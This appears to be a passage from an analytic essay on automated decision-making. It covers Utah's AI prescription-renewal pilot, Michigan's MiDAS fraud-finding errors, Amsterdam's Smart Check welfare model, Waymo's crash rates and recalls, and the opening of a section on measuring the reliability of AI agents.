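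Delay also harms patients. The memo cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year in connection with not taking medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, but his figure includes people who cannot afford the drug, and a faster renewal would not help them. The state does not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Neither side has measured how often ordinary renewals in Utah go wrong, which is the error rate Doctronic would have to beat.

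The criticism changed the terms. The May memo proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. For blood thinners, it proposed screening questions about bleeding, planned surgery and interacting drugs, and a "yes" to any of them would send the patient to a physician. Patients on blood thinners would also need current lab results on file and a physician visit at about 90 days. The memo set similar conditions for long-term steroids and one diuretic. It also proposed that Doctronic delete the clause in its terms of service denying liability for malpractice, and stop applying its damages cap (the greater of $200 or six months of fees) to renewals. The state's later slides list one drug removed, presumably flecainide, along with clearer liability terms and stronger requirements on health records.

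### The pilot in late 2026

In August 2026, seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one, so Doctronic had not yet made an autonomous decision under the agreement. News reports nevertheless regularly describe it as renewing prescriptions by itself. In July 2026, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to fully automate refills soon. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought permission from the FDA. The company considers its system part of medical practice, which states regulate, but some experts think the system falls under federal jurisdiction.

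Utah has started an independent evaluation to check the data Doctronic reported, and has set up a joint working group with the medical board. The agreement's first term ran until 24 October 2026 and could be extended once, by up to 12 months.

*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October, Nolla and August AI had joined Doctronic and Legion in running pilots, and the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on to the programme. In its slides, the state asks the medical board to help assess about 40 further proposals. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, considers most of Doctronic's medicines low risk but warns in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that approving one use of AI tends to lead quickly to many more. Pavelle hopes to add diabetes and weight-loss drugs that Doctronic first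 left out for safety because patients inject them. Results from the current list would not show whether the system can renew those drugs safely, so each new class of drug would need its own period in which renewals are reviewed before they are issued.

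## Accusations of benefit fraud in Michigan and Amsterdam

Utah had physicians check every renewal while it gathered results. From late 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency instead let a computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), find people guilty of fraud, penalise them and start collecting the money. The agency learned how often the system was wrong only after switching that function off.

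Michigan commissioned the automated system when money was short. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that unemployment in the state had peaked at 15.3%, the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor thought the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments.

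### How MiDAS found fraud

The fullest account of the process is in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, an order by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit against two of the state's contractors. MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with what their employers said they had paid. A mismatch led to a flag, then a questionnaire, a finding, a notice and finally collection, all of which could happen without human involvement.

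Some of the mismatches were artefacts of how MiDAS recorded pay. The agency asked employers to list a worker's pay for each of the 13 weeks in a quarter. If an employer gave only a total, MiDAS divided it equally among the weeks, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained in a separate ruling. For example, a worker might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lose the job and claim benefits for the other eight. MiDAS would then record $500 of earnings in every week, so the worker would seem to have drawn benefits while working.

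Claimants had 10 days to answer the questionnaire online, or 14 on paper. MiDAS treated a failure to reply as proof of intentional fraud. It also treated certain multiple-choice answers as proof, even when the claimant indicated that any false information was unintentional. The agency's previous form had warned people that not replying would lead to a finding of fraud, but the questionnaire gave no such warning and no facts about the allegation. The court noted that MiDAS had no programming to determine whether anyone had meant to mislead the agency.

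Questionnaires could also arrive long after people had stopped looking for them. Patti Jo Cahoo's benefits ended in June 2013. The questionnaire appeared in her online account in May 2014, and a year later the agency found her guilty of fraud because she had not replied. It demanded $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380, four times as much. (An examiner had opened the case, and Cahoo admitted deleting some of the agency's emails.)

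The notices explained why the agency thought it had overpaid, but not why it thought the claimant had lied. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS issued demands for payment with interest and intercepted tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency garnished wages. Carr reports that people lost homes and vehicles and went bankrupt.

People who appealed on time could still have money taken. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) recounts how the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested before the deadline, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. That September, it accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits.

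The agency had little financial reason to look for such mistakes. It established more than 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, over five times the yearly average, according to Michigan Public (2015). Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that a fund made up of penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that legislators took $10 million from it to help balance the budget.

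### What the 93% figure measures

The 93% error rate often quoted for MiDAS covers only the cases in a first review. The state re-examined 22,427 of 53,633 flagged cases (42%) and found no fraud in 20,965 of those it reviewed (93.5%), according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The Associated Press (2017) adds that the computer had handled the reviewed cases alone.

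The rate was lower when the state reviewed the remaining cases. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers all 62,784 cases from October 2013 to August 2015 in which people received a fraud penalty and did not appeal.

| How the agency had decided | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
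| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The percentages imply about 44,000 reversals, or 70% of the total. If the first 22,427 cases are among the 40,195, the state reversed about 74% of the rest. So 85% is the better figure for the fully automated findings, and 93% describes the cases the state reviewed first. Carr says about 40,000 people were wrongly accused, but the review counted cases, and one person could have several.

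In most of the reversed cases, the agency had overpaid the claimant, but the claimant had not intended fraud. MiDAS may therefore have been tolerable at detecting overpayments, but it was very unreliable at identifying intent. The finding of intent raised Cahoo's debt to five times the original sum.

The lower reversal rate for cases that investigators saw suggests that they helped, although they may have received different kinds of cases. The investigators still got 44% wrong. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, understood that no human took part in the fraud determinations. Later evidence showed that staff had taken part in some, but they could apply the same logic trees, under which an unanswered questionnaire meant fraud. Reviewers cannot correct a system's rules if they must follow them. One contractor had advised the agency to have an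 examiner review each decision the system recommended, though it also wanted staff to become less reluctant to find fraud.

Michigan has since banned penalties based on a discrepancy found by computer unless someone at the agency has examined evidence of intent, according to MichiganVotes' *2015 House Bill 4982 / 2016 Public Act 522*. By August 2017 the state was refunding $20.8 million. In July 2022 the state's Supreme Court ruled 4-3 that claimants could seek damages for a breach of their constitutional right to due process. A court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Bridge Michigan reports about 3,200 claimants in the case, so the settlement averages about $6,250 each before legal fees.

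Claimants did worse in the federal lawsuit. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, Sutton (2023) ruled for two agency supervisors because the four remaining plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures in their own cases violated clearly established law.

MiDAS ran on fixed rules, and the district court called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". But machine learning would not have solved its main problem, because no model could reliably infer a person's intent from wage records. A model trained on the agency's earlier fraud findings might have learned to treat unanswered letters as a sign of fraud. A modern language model could at least read an explanation in the claimant's own words, but someone would have to make sure the claimant had received the question.

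### When fraud is rare

Even a good detector accuses many innocent people when few claims are fraudulent. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims, 2% of them fraudulent. Its detector flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 fraudulent claims | 1,800 | 200 |
| 98,000 honest claims | 4,900 | 93,100 |

Of the 6,700 flags, 4,900 (73%) are wrong. For 95% of the flags to be right, the detector could flag only about 95 of the 98,000 honest claims, which requires a specificity of 99.9%.

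An investigator can make up for much of this by gathering new information. Suppose investigators contact everyone the detector flags, clear 95% of the honest claimants and confirm 90% of the frauds. The agency would then accuse 1,620 people correctly and 245 wrongly, so 87% of its accusations would be right. An investigator who only looks at the same mismatched records would help much less. The 4,900 honest claimants would still go through an investigation, and how bad that is depends on what investigators do.

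### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, investigators may demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. More than half of their investigations of welfare applications find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished *MIT Technology Review* story. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to replace the caseworkers who chose which applications to send to investigators.

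Smart Check could not reject anyone, because Amsterdam wanted to avoid repeating a recent scandal. The Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, with the help of an algorithm, and had resigned over it in 2021. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, one employee checks whether a flagged case deserves investigation, a second investigates it, and a third decides.

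Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each piece of information, so staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 items, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the tests in detail. The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differently, but which group fared worse depended on the measure.

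| Measure for the original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants it flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Flags among applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but harder on Dutch applicants by the last, because its flags on them were more often mistaken. As with predictions of reoffending, no adjustment can equalise all four measures when the groups' base rates differ. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Applicants with a non-Western nationality fared worst by that measure, with a rate almost twice that of applicants with a Western nationality.

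The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before they automate a task. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to send Dutch applicants and women to investigators without cause.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western nationality. It did the reverse for applications that had not deserved investigation. The model then wrongly flagged the two groups at almost the same rate, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. However, Lighthouse found that the correction had widened a gap the city had not examined, between full-time parents and other applicants.

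### The live pilot

The city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check in 2023. The model led to more investigations, and its flags were about as likely to be right as caseworkers' flags. Its bias had also reversed, so that it was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

Lighthouse suggests that the extra investigations happened because the training data differed from the normal caseload. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally sent only about 7% of people to investigators, so a threshold that suited the training data was too low in practice. This is distribution shift, and raising the threshold would probably have fixed the problem. The reversed bias is harder to explain.

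Chance could also explain part of the reversal. Suppose equal numbers of men and women applied and the model wrongly flagged 160 people in all. A 22% gap would then mean it wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men, and an unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. With 480 wrong flags, an unbiased model would produce such a gap only about one time in thirty.

The city's own evaluation was more favorable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a city research platform, it found that Smart Check appeared to work better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but could not determine whether the model discriminated. The reports also disagree about whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications during the pilot. Lighthouse writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers. If so, the city had only earlier results to compare it with, and neither conclusion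 about the model's accuracy is firm.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 and said it would have been very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The hoped-for savings were €2.4 million a year. The register marks the tool as out of use but still lists better accuracy and more equal treatment among its advantages.

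Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects that the city went back to caseworkers whose bias it had measured but not corrected. His objection is fair, but the pilot had not shown that the model was better than the caseworkers. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. The city could have raised the threshold and repeated the trial without investigating applicants or otherwise affecting them, though this would have cost money.

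Other critics opposed the project regardless of its test results. A council of benefit recipients and advocates called it disproportionate because only around 3% of applications are fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, doubted that it was legitimate to judge people by such predictions at all, and *Against Predictive Optimization* raises a similar objection. He asked why the city did not instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to assistance but do not apply.

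### Automating approvals but not refusals

The imaginary fraud detector is wrong in 73% of its flags, but only 200 of the 93,300 claims it clears are fraudulent, or 0.2%. It is therefore too unreliable to refuse claims but may be reliable enough to approve them. Many agencies could let software approve the clear cases and leave every refusal to a person.

The costs of the errors also support this rule. If a referral costs $20 and staff err in 0.5% of cases, the referral formula limits the error rate to 0.9% when each error costs $5,000, as a wrong refusal might. If a wrong approval costs the agency only $300, the limit rises to about 7%. The rule works less well where a wrong approval is the dangerous error, as in Utah's prescription renewals or when software clears a chest X-ray as normal.

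Canada's immigration department has used this approach for visitor visas since 2018. It began with online applications from China and India and expanded in 2022 to all online applications from outside Canada. Software sorts the applications using rules based partly on officers' past decisions. It can determine that a routine applicant meets the eligibility criteria, such as being likely to leave Canada at the end of the visit, but an officer still checks for criminal and security problems before anyone gets a visa. Officers assess the remaining applications themselves, and the software may not refuse an application or recommend refusal. Amsterdam is more cautious with its tax relief tool, which it has used since July 2025. The tool identifies requests that qualify, but an employee makes every final decision, according to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*.

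Several American states now apply a similar rule to health insurers, which often require patients to get approval before treatment. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, reserves decisions about medical necessity for licensed clinicians and bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on those grounds. Texas and Maryland adopted comparable limits that took effect in autumn 2025. Nebraska's law, effective January 2026, is weaker because it only prevents AI from being the sole basis for a denial. Arizona's, effective July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually. State insurance laws generally do not cover employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, so many Americans lack these protections.

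A person can sign a decision without really reviewing it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected payment requests in batches after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Arizona's requirement of individual review addresses this problem more directly than a rule that only specifies who must sign.

### The people left in the queue

People whom the software does not approve may still be worse off than before. They wait while others get an answer at once, and a long enough delay amounts to a refusal that nobody has to justify. An official who knows that the software has already approved the easy cases may also treat everyone else as suspect. If the software was trained on past approvals, groups that officials used to refuse unfairly will have to wait more often.

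Whether the wait gets longer depends on what the agency does with the time it saves. Suppose an office receives 1,000 applications a week and has just enough staff to handle them. If software approves 400, the staff can spend two-thirds more time on each of the other 600, or answer them sooner. If the office cuts its staff by half, the remaining staff can handle only 500 of those 600, and the queue grows by 100 every week.

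Suspicion is harder to prevent, but an agency can hide the software's result from officials and mix a random sample of the easy cases into their work, so that officials can infer little about an applicant from being assigned the file. The same sample would show whether the automatic approvals are sound. The agency should also set a deadline for every decision and, for each group separately, compare waiting times and refusal rates in the manual queue with those from before the change.

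## Driverless taxis and the conditions they are approved for

A driverless taxi that meets a flooded road has to act within seconds and can't put the decision in a queue, as an agency can with a doubtful benefit claim. Its operator therefore limits where and when it drives. The stated conditions in which an automated vehicle is designed to work, such as roads, weather and speed, are called its operational design domain. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on similar streets, but it has also filed at least five recalls since December 2025 because its cars mishandled school buses, floods, closed roads and police directing traffic.

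### How a driverless taxi stays within its limits

Waymo describes its cars as Level 4 on a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board, explains that a Level 4 vehicle does all the driving itself, but only in particular areas or conditions. If something fails, it has to stop safely without a driver taking over.

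Limits on place and road type are the easiest to enforce. If the operator leaves freeways off the map, the software never plans a route along one. Weather is harder because it changes during a trip, so the operator has to combine forecasts and official alerts with what the cars' sensors detect. When conditions become unsuitable, the operator can pause the service or close certain roads to its cars. A car already on the road can stop or contact a remote agent, who gives information or advice but does not drive.

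Each of these safeguards has failed at least once in the past year. In May 2026 a Waymo got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. The company told AJC (2026), the city's newspaper, that the flooding had begun before any flash-flood advisory. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out the traffic lights, and Waymo's cars stopped and blocked other vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Stopping is usually the safest response when a single car meets a situation it can't handle, but many cars stopping at once can create a new hazard.

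On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo with nobody inside correctly stopped for a school bus that was loading children, then sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car had referred an uncertain case to a person, as a good referral system should, but the person gave the wrong answer.

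### When the driver has to enforce the limits

Driver-assistance systems often rely on the driver to stay within their limits. In May 2016 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision, hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla had designed the system for limited-access roads, which have no crossing traffic, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. The NTSB recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

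In March 2019 another Tesla driver died in almost the same way in Delray Beach, Florida. The NTSB concluded that Tesla's failure to restrict where drivers could use Autopilot had contributed to the crash. Tesla argued that such restrictions did not suit a driver-assistance system, because the driver decides where it is safe to use. But a driver who relies on the system too much is also likely to misjudge where it works.

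Waymo can enforce its limits more easily, since it owns every car and passengers can't switch the system on outside those limits. A human supervisor is not necessarily a better safeguard. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* includes a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where an automated test vehicle with a safety driver on board struck a pedestrian.

### Crash rates against human benchmarks

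Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
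| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on about 3 Waymo crashes, compared with the benchmark's prediction of about 58. Chance alone could not plausibly explain that gap, even with so few crashes. If the benchmark is right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%.

The benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Waymo's researchers give more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would make Waymo look too good in one city and too bad in the other.

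Waymo has to report even minor contact to the regulator, whereas many human drivers never call the police after a crash. The researchers raise the human injury rate to allow for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. They do not correct the other two human rates, which probably makes Waymo's advantage on those measures look smaller than it is.

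Waymo did this analysis itself, which is a reason for caution, but outsiders can check it because the regulator publishes the crash reports and Waymo provides its mileage and the list of crashes in each category. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) used the method in a peer-reviewed journal article, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which analysed the first 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) needs no mileage data because it compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars from several companies with the mix for human drivers. This comparison cannot show whether driverless cars crash less, but its results fit Waymo's finding that the largest reduction is at intersections.

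The gains vary by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the 404 the benchmark predicts. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the predicted 169, and these made up almost half of all its injury crashes. Waymo does not report who was at fault in the rear-end crashes, so in some of them a human driver may have hit a taxi that was braking properly.

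The comparison also has gaps. It does not adjust for time of day, although human drivers crash more often late at night, and none of the cities gets much snow. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, even if the taxi's behaviour made two other cars collide. Police records also omit vehicles that were not touched, so the comparison is fair on this point, but it would miss some of the harm from a taxi that stops in a strange place. The largest gap is freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a comparison.

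### Why deaths are harder to rule out

Human drivers in the United States cause so few deaths per mile that even a very dangerous car could go a long way without killing anyone. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to go that far. Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show the same for injuries.

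Stronger claims take far more driving. A company would need about 11 billion miles to show with 95% confidence that its fleet has 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting that difference if it exists. The same test for injuries takes 161 million miles. Waymo has driven more than 161 million miles but far fewer than 11 billion, so it can report a firm result for injuries but not for deaths.

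Waymo has probably driven more than 275 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring driverless cars, reports 170.7 million miles in four cities by the end of 2025. The total for those cities reached 262.7 million by June, an increase of about 3.5 million a week. At that pace, the whole fleet would have passed 275 million in early July and would be near 350 million by December.

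But the calculation requires those miles to be free of deaths. Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, though there has been at least one. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several vehicles stopped at a light, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. The taxi was not to blame, but Waymo's other figures count crashes regardless of fault. One death raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and two raise it to about 578 million.

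Even a very safe fleet can fail this test by bad luck. If Waymo's true death rate were 80% below the national one, its fleet would still have a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. A single death would be weak evidence about whether the cars are safer than people, and no deaths over that distance would show only that they are probably no worse.

The calculation also assumes that the car and its use stay the same. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a mailing-list exchange in which the safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini makes this point. Waymo updates its software often and keeps adding cities, yet its totals combine every version. Miles driven on earlier versions are still useful evidence if later versions are similar or better, but an update can introduce a new fault.

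### Taxis that stopped for school buses and then drove on

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. From September 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed and then drove past while the lights were still flashing. Waymo traced the fault to one software release in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

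Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, so it could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and make the car move on. Each feature was reasonable separately, but the combination caused this error, and only in an encounter that makes up a tiny share of driving.

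Waymo found the cause in October, updated the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, and filed the recall in December. The company knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions. Such a fast repair is an advantage over ordinary cars, whose owners may ignore a recall for years, but the original update had spread the fault through the whole fleet just as quickly.

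When the regulator opened a new investigation of 2,895 vehicles in November 2026, it said that most of the incidents had happened after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's school district had recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six. In one of the Austin cases, the car moved off while a student was crossing the street. Waymo replied that its cars have had no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and not every violation leads to a citation.

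The software fix alone could not have prevented the January incident, because the remote agent made the mistake. Koopman concludes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully address the problem. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has also raised concerns about companies' use of remote operators.

None of these violations appears in Waymo's crash rates, because no car hit anyone. Even if one of the cars had seriously injured a child, the count of serious crashes would have risen only from about 3 to 4, and the reduction would have fallen from 95% to 93%. To find a fault like this, a company has to count its cars' encounters with stopped school buses and measure the share they handle correctly.

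### Floods and closed freeways

The flood recall narrowed the operational design domain before Waymo had a software repair. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross but only slowed down before driving in, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* mentions a car that floodwater swept into a creek in San Antonio, presumably the same one.

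The same day, Waymo changed what it calls the "approved scope of operation" for all 3,791 vehicles, using weather controls and new maps to keep them off fast roads when and where flooding was likely. The car in Atlanta still got stuck a month later. Another Waymo carrying an AJC videographer that day stopped three times and took two and a half hours to complete a 20-minute commute. Waymo then paused all service in six southern cities, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*. A pause is a crude limit, but unlike the weather controls, it doesn't depend on predicting which roads will flood.

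Closed freeways have been a more persistent problem. In May 2026 Waymo suspended all its freeway rides to improve how its cars handled construction zones (Tolomia, 2026, *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*). In June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones*). Some of its cars had driven past ramp closure signs and into the construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

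By November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* summarises the department's reasons. On separate occasions, three cars had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame, and a fourth had tried to get past a police car that was deliberately slowing traffic. The department called the taxis an "imminent hazard to public safety".

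Days later Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the entire fleet, though another report gives 3,871. Waymo had an update ready for the intersection fault but was still working on the freeway fault.

California's order is consistent with Waymo's injury figures because the injury comparison leaves out freeways. Good results on city streets are weak evidence of how the taxis will handle a closed lane on a road where traffic moves at 65 miles an hour. The department limited its order to freeways, so the taxis could keep running in the conditions for which there is good evidence.

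### Which human should a driverless taxi beat?

The usual standard is the average human driver, since that is roughly who would otherwise be driving. A taxi that crashes less often than the drivers it replaces reduces injuries. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that early deployment could help the cars improve sooner and save more lives overall. Waymo cites later RAND modelling that reached the same conclusion. RAND also warns that crashes by cars that are not quite ready could provoke a backlash strong enough to stop the industry.

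The average human driver's record includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a careful driver is a more demanding standard. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. Without those deaths, and with the same number of miles driven, the human rate would fall to about 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 466 million miles without a death to show that it matched that rate. Supporters of this standard can argue that the law already expects drivers to be sober and attentive, and that a pedestrian should not face more risk from a machine than from someone who obeys the law.

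The crash rate of careful drivers is hard to measure because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Waymo tests its software's collision avoidance against a model of such a driver, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for one. The nearest real-world comparison is with people in newer cars, which have better safety equipment. In an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than that group and 92% fewer than drivers in general. This answers the objection that Waymo is only safer than old cars, but the newer-car group still includes drunk drivers, so the analysis does not show how Waymo compares with careful ones.

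Even a perfect model of an attentive driver's reactions would leave out some of the precautions careful drivers take. According to the NTSB, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, and the child reported minor injuries. The car had braked before the impact. A reaction test would measure whether a person could have braked sooner, but a careful driver might already have slowed down because children were nearby.

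A third standard is that driverless cars should not fail in ways that competent drivers do not. Other road users learn to expect human mistakes, and a child who sees a car stop for a school bus has good reason to think it will stay stopped. One fault can also affect thousands of cars on the same day. And a lower average crash rate does not make up for the harm to people hurt by a new kind of failure, such as schoolchildren who never ride in the taxis.

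Taken literally, though, this standard could keep a much safer car off the road because of one rare, strange mistake. It can also make human drivers look better than they are. Of the six vehicles that passed the school bus in Austin on 12 January, one was a Waymo and five were driven by people. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass school buses illegally before it decided to file the recall, but the comparison with Waymo's own rate is not public.

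An operator can use the human average to decide whether to run the service at all, and still exclude particular conditions in which its cars fail badly. Austin's school district proposed such an exclusion when it asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. Tanya Topka, who runs the federal regulator's defect investigations, asked the company whether it would comply. The January incident happened at 7:55 on a school morning, so Waymo was still driving during some of those hours.

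That exclusion would also have a drawback, because human drivers have more injury crashes per mile. In Austin, they have 3.25 per million miles, while Waymo has 0.52. If Waymo's taxis drive 50,000 miles a week there during those hours, and people drove those miles instead, the city could expect about one extra injury crash every seven weeks. Most of these crashes would be minor. Whether the exclusion is worth the extra crashes depends on how likely the taxis are to hit a child, and 19 violations without a collision are not enough evidence to determine that.

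A narrower limit would disrupt service less. Waymo could use its maps to keep cars off streets where school buses are stopping, as it did for roads that might flood, and lift the restriction after enough successful tests. 300 varied encounters with a stopped bus without a failure would indicate a failure rate below about 1%. The tests would have to include the remote agents, because the car in Austin had stopped correctly before one of them gave it the wrong answer.

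## General-purpose AI agents and their uneven reliability

A driverless taxi does one job, so its operator can list the roads and weather conditions in which it may work. A general-purpose AI agent has no such list, because a company can use the same agent to handle customer emails and accounts, and staff can change its job by typing a new instruction.

It is hard to draw up a reliability profile for a general-purpose agent. The trial of IDx-DR tested one question on 900 people, and its result applies to other patients like them. Nobody can run such a trial for every request an agent might receive, and people who try a few requests extrapolate badly from the results, as Vafa and colleagues found with language models. An agent's mistakes also take more forms than false positives and false negatives, because it can refund the wrong amount, email the wrong person or delete a file. Many jobs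 also involve a long series of steps. If each of 20 steps goes right 99% of the time and the agent never corrects an error, the job succeeds only 82% of the time.

A deployer can make the problem smaller by treating each kind of job, such as refunds under $50 or edits to a test copy of a website, as its own decision context. The deployer then has to decide what to measure in each.

### Four dimensions of reliability

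Rabanser and colleagues took their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. They group their twelve metrics into four dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers | How the researchers measured it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts at a task end the same way, follow similar steps and cost similar amounts | They ran each task five times |
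| Robustness | Whether the agent copes when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request | They divided the success rate under each change by the normal one, with a maximum score of 1 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results and separates successes from failures | They asked the agent to rate its confidence after each task |
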